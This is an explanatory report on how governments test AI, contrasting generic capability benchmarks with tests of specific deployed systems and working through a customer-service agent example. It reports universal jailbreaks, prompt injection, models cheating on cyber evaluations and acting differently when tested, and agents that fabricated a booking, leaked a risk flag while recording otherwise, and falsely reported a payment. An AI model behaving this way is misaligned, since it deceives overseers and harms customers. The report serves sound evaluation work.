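# Generic and System-Specific Testing in Government AI Audit Programmes

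## Two kinds of government AI testing

Governments test AI for two broad purposes, to learn what AI in general can do and to judge particular products. In chemistry, for example, a government can measure how much the AI models now on the market help people with no chemistry training do laboratory work that normally takes a trained chemist. The results describe current AI as a whole, and most of them should still be useful after the next product launch. A government can also ask one company's chatbot for the same help, with the company's filters switched on, and see whether it refuses. This test shows whether that version of the product has a weakness the company should fix.

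The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done both kinds of testing and reports results from each in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who consulted it more often were more likely to succeed, though more motivated people may have asked more questions. In another study, non-experts' odds of writing feasible step-by-step lab instructions for recovering a virus were 4.7 times higher with AI models than with the internet alone. AISI has also attacked the filters on individual companies' products and got past them in every system it tried.

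### The bodies that do the testing

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was set up in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

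Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of NIST, the US federal standards agency, and has had two other names, the US AI Safety Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

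Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which other firms can adapt to many tasks. Its authority comes from the Act, whereas AISI and CAISI work by agreement with AI companies.

The UK, the US and the EU also belong, with seven other countries, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members finished their first joint guidance for independent testers in summer 2026, around the time of a Seoul meeting described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

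### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained network itself. A *system* is a model plus the components used with it, such as instructions, filters, tools, memory and monitoring. Chatbots and coding assistants are systems, and a company can build many quite different systems on the same model.

A *capability* is something a model can do, whether or not any product built on the model lets customers use it. A *safeguard* is any measure that stops people from using a capable model harmfully, or stops the model from acting harmfully. According to AISI, developers commonly train the model to refuse malicious requests, monitor conversations to catch harmful answers before the user sees them, and try to detect and ban malicious users. Refusal training changes the model itself, while monitoring operates outside it, so the line between model and system is less clear than the definitions suggest.

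*Elicitation* is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best possible performance. AISI once spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points with no change to the model itself. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester put too little effort into elicitation, and AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

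An *evaluation* is any structured test or study of a model or system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the usual methods. In a capability test, evaluators check whether a model can perform a given task. In a benchmark, they grade different models on one fixed set of questions. In red-teaming, people try to break through a model's safeguards. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

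An *audit* is an independent check of a system, an organisation or its claims against a stated standard, and testing is one of its tools. An auditor has to decide whether the standard is met, whereas an evaluation can end with a number. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish internal audits, done by a company's own staff, from external ones. They write that outsiders put little trust in internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. Government testing is external, though testers often depend on the company to provide the system.

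### A scale with three rungs

*Generic testing* is research and measurement whose results should hold for many AI models. It includes test sets, testing methods, measurements of trends, and studies of how AI could cause harm. *System-specific testing* examines one named product, in the configuration its users get, to support a decision about that product. These are the two ends of a scale, with the *model-level test* between them. A model-level test measures one named model's abilities apart from any product built on it. Tests along the scale differ in how many models the result covers and how much of the finished product is present during the test.

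The same test method can be generic or system-specific, depending on what the test is meant to find out. Uplift studies are an example. AISI commissioned a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. According to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, the trial aimed to find out what access to AI adds for attackers below expert level. This makes it generic, because the question is about AI in general. The same trial would be system-specific if it were run on one company's assistant, with its filters on, to decide whether the filters are good enough. Writing the rules for such trials is also generic work, since they should apply to future models. NIST is doing this now, and its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft guide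 until February 2027.

Benchmarks belong at the generic end. AISI has a chemistry benchmark with more than 280 open-ended questions, on which experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 48%. Each run produces a score for one model, but the same questions and human baseline can be used for any model.

A trend report is also generic, even though it draws on tests of individual models. For its trend report, AISI pooled two years of results on more than 30 systems. It found, among other things, that the best models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. AISI says it meant to show broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers. Ministers can use this trend to plan cyber defence, but they would struggle to use it to decide anything about a single company.

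Pre-release testing of a named model falls between generic and system-specific testing. In December 2024, AISI and the US institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This makes sense for testing what a model could do in the hands of the most malicious users, but it means that testers examine a version ordinary customers will never get.

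Tests of a system's safeguards are system-specific. AISI's experts posed as attackers against two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets a system to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the older system and more than seven hours on the newer one. AISI cautions that a system that answers a forbidden question may still answer it wrongly, or in terms a novice cannot use.

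Some faults exist only in the finished product. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI's work with NIST had yielded insights into two new vulnerabilities in the company's systems. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computers an AI agent could access in a given session, and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's engineers thought the flaws were useless to an attacker until researchers combined them with a known way of hijacking agents. Testing the model alone would almost certainly not have revealed these flaws, because a model on its own has no user session to take over.

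Inspecting a hiring tool is the most system-specific case. The EU AI Act classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, and Verma and colleagues write that assessors of high-risk systems examine technical documentation and risk-management procedures and test the system itself. The inspector of a tool that ranks job applicants wants to know whether it ranks them accurately and without discrimination, so the underlying model's knowledge of chemistry is irrelevant. For now the example is partly hypothetical, since the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). NIST's draft on testing AI applications, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), starts from a difficulty that any such inspector will face: requirements and methods differ greatly between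 uses, so evaluators have to tailor much of their work to the case.

### The proposal of 2021

The case for doing both kinds of testing goes back at least to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI developer Anthropic. They argued that AI kept surprising governments, which relied on slow, one-off consultations with experts even though the field was already producing the data officials needed. They proposed that governments measure two things over time.

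Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments monitor both AI systems already in use and the progress of AI research. For systems in use, governments would check capabilities and impacts, including harmful bias, robustness and compliance with regulation. These checks would be continual because companies keep updating their products. For research, governments could track scores on widely used benchmarks, the number of publications, and the computing power and data used for new models. Whittlestone and Clark hoped this would give early warning. They argued that anyone watching the image-recognition benchmarks could have investigated bias in facial recognition before companies sold it widely.

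Facial recognition is their best example of how generic and system-specific testing support each other. In 2018 the *Gender Shades* project audited commercial computer-vision systems from five companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. One of the companies, IBM, updated its systems in response. The project built on a dataset and methods that NIST had developed earlier. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. It also published a further 1,200 pages of analysis that identified problems in particular systems. So a publicly funded generic tool made later tests of particular products possible, and NIST's 2019 tests of many products produced a finding about the whole industry.

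The paper also notes that the plan could fail if a government sets up a measurement body with no link to the officials who make decisions. Generic testing seems to me more exposed to this risk, because no particular decision depends on its results.

Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to examine commercially available systems with no more access than an ordinary customer, except perhaps for some confidential exchange with industry about emerging security threats. One of the two worked for a company that such testing would cover, which is relevant when judging that limit. Government testing has since gone beyond it. In model-level tests, a developer hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Their proposal has no real counterpart to this, since it dealt with published research and products already on sale.

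### Audits of companies, models and applications

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) divides auditing differently, into three layers. A governance audit examines the AI developer's procedures, lines of accountability and quality management. A model audit assesses a model's capabilities and limits after initial training and before anyone adapts it for a particular use. An application audit checks over time whether the functions and effects of a product built on the model are legal and ethical.

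Model audits correspond roughly to model-level tests, and application audits to system-specific ones. Governance audits fall outside the scale because they examine an organisation, and an auditor can do much of the work with documents and interviews. Generic testing does not match any of the audit layers, because an audit needs someone to audit and a standard to apply, and a study of what AI models in general can do has neither. Such a study can supply the standard, though. To judge whether a model's chemistry skills are dangerous, for example, an auditor needs a test and a human baseline for comparison.

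Mökander and colleagues reject the view that auditors should look only at applications because harm depends on how people use a model. They call this a false dichotomy, since some risks show up only in the application while others, such as those from the choice of training data, are easier to manage at the source. That is a good reason to keep all the layers, but it does not help auditors decide how much effort each layer deserves. They also leave open who should carry out the audits.

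### The choice for regulators

A government institute has limited staff and must decide how to use their time. If an expert spends seven hours breaking one chatbot's filters, that leaves less time to write chemistry questions that would work for testing the next ten models. France's institute, INESIA, has advised the international network's members and other evaluators to ask first what decision a piece of work will inform and which results would change that decision.

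Access also limits which tests are possible. A tester can run a benchmark on a public model with an ordinary account, but a pre-release test needs the developer's cooperation and an inspection needs the company's records. Developers may not grant access. In September 2026, AISI disclosed that Anthropic was keeping one of its models, Mythos 5.1, closed to every organisation outside the US, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Regulators therefore have to decide how much of each kind of testing to do and what access to request for it.

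## How generic capability testing works

A generic capability test usually begins with a theory of how a model's abilities might lead to real-world harm, which testers often call a risk model. For example, AI could help an amateur make a dangerous chemical. The amateur has to find a method, adapt it to the equipment at hand and work out what went wrong when the first attempt fails. If testers think most amateurs give up at that last stage, they should test how well models diagnose failed experiments. Even a well-made test will measure an ability that has little effect on the risk if testers are wrong about where amateurs give up.

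Some testers don't use a risk model. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a 2025 meeting of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where government institutes and AI companies left open whether evaluations should use one. Participants noted that some evaluations, such as runs on public benchmarks, don't measure risk.

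### Turning the route into tasks

Testers then need tasks with answers they can grade. AISI uses question sets to test knowledge, longer assignments such as writing a laboratory protocol, and simulated computer networks for models to attack. Causing harm normally takes several steps, so testing single steps can mislead. In one of AISI's tests, models had to design plasmids, small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. Models with search tools could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to join them in the correct order. A test of searching alone would have made them look more dangerous than they were.

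*Best Practice*, the guidance for independent testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automatic grading can also push testers towards whatever is easy to score, at the expense of what they wanted to know.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, is a recent product of this work. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry. Scale thought existing benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, so DualChem consists of 600 realistic questions whose purpose is unclear, since the same process might make a useful material or a harmful one. Experts compiled the questions, which cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

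Scale ran about 30 leading models on DualChem. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Scale also had the models judge how dual-use each question was, meaning how easily someone could use the answer to cause harm. Their judgements often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they had marked as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

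Most people who ask dual-use questions have legitimate reasons, so a model does not necessarily fail by answering one. The concern is that a model's own estimate of the risk seems to have little effect on whether it answers. Testing a single chatbot could not reveal a pattern across 30 models. Sehwag said the aim was partly to learn how much uplift a novice could get, but measuring that requires an uplift study rather than a question set.

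### Human baselines

A score of 50% on DualChem is hard to interpret because FedScoop gives no human result to compare it with. *Behind the ChemBench Paper* describes the same difficulty with ChemBench, an earlier chemistry benchmark. Its developers asked colleagues to take the test, but the questions stored molecules as strings of text, which most chemists do not find easy to read, so the team built a website that drew the molecules. Without it, the chemists would probably have scored worse for reasons unrelated to chemistry, making the models look better than they were.

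The choice of human baseline also matters. AISI's PhD-level experts scored 38% on its biology questions. A model that beats them can probably give an amateur advice as good as an expert's, at least in theory. A novice with an internet connection would be a better baseline for testing whether the amateur could act on that advice. Baselines can also be unreliable when few people take the test, so the network wants testers to check that the human scores are statistically sound.

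### Best performance or ordinary use

Once testers have tasks and a baseline, they have to decide how much effort to put into improving the model's performance. The network agreed in February 2026 that this depends on the purpose of the test. A government that wants to know what a determined attacker could do with a model should look for the model's best performance. To find out how useful the model would be in a customer service application, testers should use instructions and tasks that resemble what customers will type.

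Giving every model identical instructions can make a comparison unfair, because wording that suits one model may suit another badly and make it seem weaker than it is. Under the guidance, testers should therefore grade all models the same way, but may adapt instructions and settings to each model when they are looking for its best performance.

How testers count successes also depends on who they expect to use the model. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of attempts. A customer who needs a correct answer the first time will get one 30% of the time. An attacker who can try ten times and recognise a success will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, if the attempts are independent. Testers call the second measure *pass@k*, where *k* is the number of attempts, and the guidance asks them to state which measure they used.

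Testers can also overdo elicitation. Those who keep adjusting the instructions until the score on a particular set of questions goes up may only have found instructions that suit those questions. The usual protection is to divide the questions into three groups with no overlap:

- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- about 70–80% for tuning the instructions and settings
- the remaining 20–30% for the final result, which nobody looks at during tuning

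The network says that using the same questions for tuning and for the final test is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are a starting point, and a tester with thousands of questions can tune on a much smaller share of them.

Computing power is another limit. AISI has usually capped each attempt at a cyber task at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, to make results comparable across models. In 2026 AISI reported that raising such caps changes measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A capped score is therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Better tools can partly make up for a low token cap. With AISI's improved setup, a model reached a 25% success rate on cyber tasks using about 13% of the tokens the ordinary setup needed.

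### Scoring

A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but grading a laboratory protocol takes judgement. AISI uses language models to grade protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It has also had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check that the scale is sensible. The network advises anyone using an AI grader to compare a sample of its marks with human marks.

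A correct answer can be worthless as evidence of capability, because models sometimes find the answer online or in a solution file that someone left in the test environment. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can cut off internet access where the task does not need it and scan the records of each run for shortcuts. They also have to watch for models that behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, which is hard to detect if the model's written reasoning does not mention the test.

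Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. A model that declines to answer a chemistry question gets no marks, even if it knows the answer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports refusal rates from 1.3% to 92.7% across models given explicitly dangerous chemistry questions. Testers therefore have to turn off or get around safeguards before a low score is good evidence of low capability.

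The same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so AISI normally gives each model ten attempts at each task and calculates a success rate per task. It then divides the standard deviation of these rates by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error, which measures how far the average might be off by chance. If a model always passes half of 100 tasks and always fails the rest, the standard error is about five percentage points. More attempts at the same tasks would not reduce it, but four times as many tasks would halve it.

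### From scores to a trend

Testers who give the same tasks to many models can plot the best score so far against release date. AISI did this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. On its biology questions, models in 2022 scored about 40% below the PhD-level baseline, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% above it. AISI also tested skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as obtaining computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The tasks were simplified versions of the real actions, and AISI cautions that success on them does not guarantee success outside the test.

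AISI's best-known trend is the growing length of the cyberattack tasks that AI models can complete. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which models succeed half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a new internal estimate in February 2026 put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Over two years, tasks would become eight times as long at the eight-month rate and about 34 times as long at the 4.7-month rate.

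Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trend lines, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The estimates also depend on the token cap, the choice of tasks and experts' guesses about how long each task takes. Still, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering. Because the two organisations used different tasks, their similar results make it less likely that the speed is an accident of one test set.

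Evaluators can also compare trends between groups of models. AISI found that the best openly downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks in 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This matters for policy because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Such a comparison requires running the same tests on both groups, which neither group's developers are obliged to do.

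### Who pays for a shared test

Generic testing resembles what economists call a public good, something that many people can use at once and that is hard to reserve for those who paid. Once a good chemistry test exists, testers can run it on the next 30 models for little more than the computing cost, and regulators in Seoul and Washington can both use it. A developer that paid for the whole test would get only a small part of the benefit, with the rest going to its rivals, and it might also get an embarrassing score. Dave, Truong and colleagues, whose simulation is described below, call evaluation "a shared measurement infrastructure" on which developers, customers, funders and regulators all rely.

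Companies build some capability tests themselves. In December 2026 OpenAI introduced MedChemBench, a set of 99 drug design problems described in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*. Its best model earned 84.5% of the available credit. OpenAI would like customers to pay for help with drug design, so it has a reason to measure this skill and publish the result. It has much less reason to fund a public test of how well its models help with chemical weapons. Companies will probably keep funding the tests that make their models look good, leaving governments to fund the rest.

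Governments could also leave each other to pay for testing. The network's ten members reduce this problem by sharing methods, but they do not share a budget, and their interests differ. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US testing centre will use the network to advocate for American interests as well as for good measurement. Contractors such as Scale also have a commercial interest in building more tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's global head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could easily build tests like DualChem "over and over again" in other fields, and these may well be useful.

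### How tests wear out

A test loses value with use, unlike a textbook public good such as a lighthouse. This happens in three ways.

The simplest is *saturation*, when the best models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. AISI's cyber tests reached this point in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all the longest tasks even with the token cap on. Without the cap, their success rates were too high to calculate a task length. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the longest task in the set takes a human 12 hours, so AISI cannot see where these models would start to fail. A saturated test still gives a minimum for what a model can do, but it can't be used to measure further progress at the stage when progress is most worrying.

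Saturation is often partial. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many questions no longer distinguish between models, but a group of hard ones still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that should, in theory, matter for real-world risk. A government may therefore be able to drop the easy questions and keep the rest, which is much cheaper than writing a new test.

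*Leakage* happens when test questions get into the text that developers use to train models. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in the training data, as Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco point out in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*. New tests have the same problem if their makers draw on published work. MedChemBench uses 117 papers and patents, and OpenAI cannot rule out that these were already in its models' training data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026).

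Developers can also *optimise for the test* without seeing its questions, by training on problems similar to those in the benchmarks that customers and journalists look at. The resulting skill is real but may not extend much beyond that kind of problem. AISI found a possible case in 2025 when it measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones. The lag was about four months on a popular index of mainstream benchmarks and up to eight months on METR's longer tasks. AISI suggested that trailing developers may optimise more heavily for the mainstream benchmarks, or that open models may be worse at long tasks. The figures do not show which explanation is right.

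A model normally stays the same during a test, and the test changes it afterwards only if the developer trains on the questions, the results or something similar. So keeping questions away from developers should slow the decay considerably. Gasser and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that AI models adapt to an evaluation while they are taking it, with no human involved.

### Publishing or withholding the questions

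Publishing a test lets outsiders rerun it, find wrong answers in it and compare new models with old ones. The network's members agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable. But publication also speeds up leakage into training data and optimisation for the test, and questions on dangerous subjects may themselves convey harmful knowledge. AISI keeps its chemistry and biology question sets private and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

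The US government also withholds test material. DualChem's questions are not public because, according to Fenkell, models overfit to widely distributed tests. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. As long as the data remain exclusive, no developer can have trained on them, and a high score will be easier to trust than one on a public benchmark.

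Secrecy can also make a benchmark a worse guide to customer satisfaction, at least in simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, funders and news media over 40 monthly rounds. Each developer has a level of ability in each of six areas, such as coding, reasoning and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities, and so is a customer group's satisfaction, but with weights that reflect what the group needs. The team measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matches best. When they replaced public benchmarks with private ones, the gap shrank on ten of the 13 benchmarks but widened on the other three.

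This happens because the simulation assumes that hidden questions weigh abilities a little differently from the public version. A developer's score therefore changes by **c** · (**w**_private − **w**_public), its ability in each area multiplied by the change in that area's weight, summed over the six areas. The clinical reasoning benchmark mostly measures medical knowledge, but its private version weighted reasoning more heavily. The simulated developers were stronger in reasoning, so their scores rose although no model had become more useful to doctors. When the team hid the questions but kept the weights the same, no consistent widening appeared.

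This is weak evidence against secrecy. In the runs where fixed rules made the decisions, 93–96% of the change in the gap came from the reweighting and very little from developers behaving differently. The simulation also covers a consumer market, and Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses. It does support a narrower warning that a secret test can drift away from its public description and that outsiders will have trouble noticing.

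For tests of dangerous abilities, withholding the questions is clearly better. Testers can publish the method, and several governments can hold copies of the questions so that someone other than the author can check them. For ordinary skills the choice is closer, and a government might publish a sample and withhold the rest. Either way, the test will have a limited life. When a developer runs its model on its own computers, testers have to send it the questions, so even a secret set becomes a little less secret with each use. Gasser and colleagues recommend a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, so that a test lapses unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. Governments that pay for a test set should therefore also budget for its replacement.

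## How a particular deployed system is tested

Generic tests become less useful as models improve or developers learn the questions. A system-specific test can go out of date as soon as the company changes its product, and testers have to build much of it from scratch because no public benchmark covers one shop's refund policy. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), published in July by Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), gives a procedure for building such tests. It adapts the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm regulator.

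In an invented example, an online electronics shop wants an AI agent to handle its customer service. The agent chats with customers, looks up their orders, reads the refund policy and can pay refunds of up to $200 on its own. It must refer larger refunds, and any customer the shop has flagged as suspicious, to a human supervisor.

### Listing the risks

Testers start by asking what the agent can do, how each ability could go wrong, what the existing safeguards would miss and how much harm would follow. A chatbot without tools might invent a refund policy. The shop's agent could also pay the wrong person, exceed its limit, or tell a customer that it has sent money when it has not. It could leak customers' data by mistake or because someone tricked it. One such trick is *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email attachment. Singapore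 AISI also wants testers to consider what happens when a tool fails, for example if the payment service goes down halfway through a refund.

Few companies can test for everything, so IMDA suggests ranking risks by severity and likelihood. Several of IMDA's risk factors apply to the shop's agent, which deals with the public, accepts free text, connects to other systems and acts without human approval. Bias matters less here than in a hiring tool, though testers might still check whether customers who write poor English get fewer refunds.

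### Copying the real environment

Testers should reach the agent the way customers do, with the same tools, filters and memory of past conversations. They must also check that the developer has given them the version customers will use. The test copy must be isolated from live services so that testing doesn't pay out real refunds.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea built such copies for 12 everyday tasks, including a refund request. The institutes ran most of the tools locally and filled them with invented data, so they could set dates to suit each scenario. They also included irrelevant files so that the agent had to pick out what it needed, as it would once deployed.

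An unconvincing test copy of a site can change how an agent behaves. When an outside booking site would not open, one agent in the joint test concluded that it was in a "demo/test environment" and made up a flight reservation. This was rare and happened only in the flight-booking task. But if a shop's test site looks fake, the results may not show how its agent behaves on the real site.

### Writing the test cases

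The test cases should resemble real customer requests, cover the important kinds of request and include different kinds of customer. For the shop, testers might list six requests (a faulty product, a late return, a missing parcel, a duplicate charge, a flagged customer, a stolen account) and four customers (polite, confused, pushy, dishonest). Ten cases of each of the 24 combinations would give 240 conversations. IMDA recommends at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the stakes are higher.

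Records of real conversations are the best test material, but a new product has none. Testers can instead have another language model play the customer, as the two institutes did. Their simulated customers sometimes invented booking details, though less often once the institutes gave the simulator more information about its role. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated customer began acting as the assistant. Testers who rely on simulated customers need to read some of the transcripts, or they may blame the agent for the simulator's mistakes.

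### Scoring the outcome and the steps

Singapore AISI recommends scoring an agent's steps as well as the outcome, because an agent that refunds the right customer might still have paid before checking the customer's identity or opened other people's records. If the shop prescribes a fixed sequence, such as checking the customer's identity, the order and the policy, then paying and confirming, testers can compare the agent's actions with it. An agent with more freedom may get the right result through different steps, so testers should check milestones and the final state of the records, for example whether the refund appears exactly once in the payment database.

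Testers also have to compare what the agent did with what it reported. In the joint test's refund task, the customer had an internal risk flag, and policy required the agent to involve a supervisor without mentioning the flag. The agent stated this rule correctly in its written reasoning, then sent the customer a message that included the "critical" risk level and the watchlist entry, and afterwards recorded that it had revealed no flags. In the flight-booking task, an agent clicked the payment button and, without checking the page that followed, reported a completed payment and added two flights to a calendar. A tester who read only the final message would have counted that run as a success.

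The institutes wrote five to 15 yes/no criteria for each task and kept correctness separate from safety. They made the criteria as factual as they could, asking whether an email contained API keys (passwords that programs use) instead of whether it contained anything sensitive. If an agent never reached the risky step, they marked the safety criterion "not applicable", because otherwise an agent that failed early would have looked safe.

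A language model did the marking, and people checked a 10% sample. They agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. This is good evidence for automatic marking when the criteria are this narrow, but much weaker evidence for vaguer questions, such as whether the agent treated an upset customer well.

### Setting pass marks

IMDA wants organisations to set their pass marks before testing, so that they don't change them to suit the results. They may adjust a mark later if they have evidence and write down the reason.

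A system should not pass if certain failures happen even once. For the shop, these might include revealing another customer's payment details or paying more than $200 without approval. Other failures are usually better judged by comparison. The shop could require that the agent make no more wrong refunds than its human staff or the previous version. An overall average is not enough, because an application that is 99% accurate may fail dangerously in the remaining 1%.

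Singapore's government tests its agencies' AI applications with Litmus, a service that uses 1,600 prompts meant to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers. The default pass mark is 95% safe responses, so an application could give 80 bad answers and still pass. A single serious failure, such as advice that could mislead citizens, requires investigation whatever the overall score. The 95% mark is more defensible than it sounds, since most citizens will never try to provoke such answers.

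### What a clean result proves

Suppose the shop's agent handles 300 test conversations without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Testers can then say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

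For 300 clean trials the limit is 1%, so if the shop has a million conversations, as many as 10,000 could go wrong. The true rate may be far lower, but this test cannot show that. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. IMDA's minimum test sizes therefore look small, because a perfect score on 50 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 6%, and a perfect score on 200 is compatible with a rate of 1.5%.

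Rare failures need far more trials. Catching a failure that occurs in 0.01% of prompts with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, and 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing even one such failure. In a report on Singapore's assurance pilot by the AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, a guest contributor from the testing firm Guardrails AI wrongly wrote that about 10,000 prompts would give 99.99% confidence. IMDA's guidelines repeat the figure.

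The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running 30 prompts ten times each does not give 300 independent trials, since it covers only 30 situations.

### Attackers do not sample at random

The rule does not hold when someone is trying to make the agent fail. Suppose one message in ten million contains wording that makes the agent skip its checks. Testers who draw 300 messages at random have a 0.003% chance of picking one. A fraudster instead tries one phrasing after another, keeping whatever gets the agent closer to paying. Once he finds the right wording, he can use it every time and sell it to others. The shop then loses money repeatedly, even though the failure rate for ordinary customers is still one in ten million.

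Testers have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would and report how much effort the search took. AISI, for example, timed its experts' attempts to find universal jailbreaks. IMDA lists the number of messages needed to get an unsafe answer as one measure of effort. To test the chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport, the firm PRISM Eval used a program that rewrote its attacks based on how unsafe the previous answers were.

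Testers can start with public collections of attacks. The testing firm Advai ran 300 samples from one collection and 100 from another against CheckMate, a WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams, and added 386 prompts that people wrote for this test. According to IMDA, the human-written prompts were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service. If testers search for a successful attack and find none, this shows only that they did not find one with the time and skill they had, and no formula like 3/*n* applies.

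### When a result expires

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. If the shop's supplier replaces the underlying model, the agent may interpret the same refund policy differently. If the shop lets the agent change delivery addresses, a fraudster could redirect a parcel and then claim a refund because it never arrived, a combination the testers had no reason to check before. A result can also become outdated without any change to the product, if someone publishes a new way of hijacking agents.

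UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, suggests testing again on three occasions:

- when a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks, during training or after release
- when the developer changes the system significantly, for instance by adding web search, training it further for a special field or letting it take in longer inputs
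- when an outside advance, such as new software for building agents or a new way around safeguards, lets users get more out of the same system

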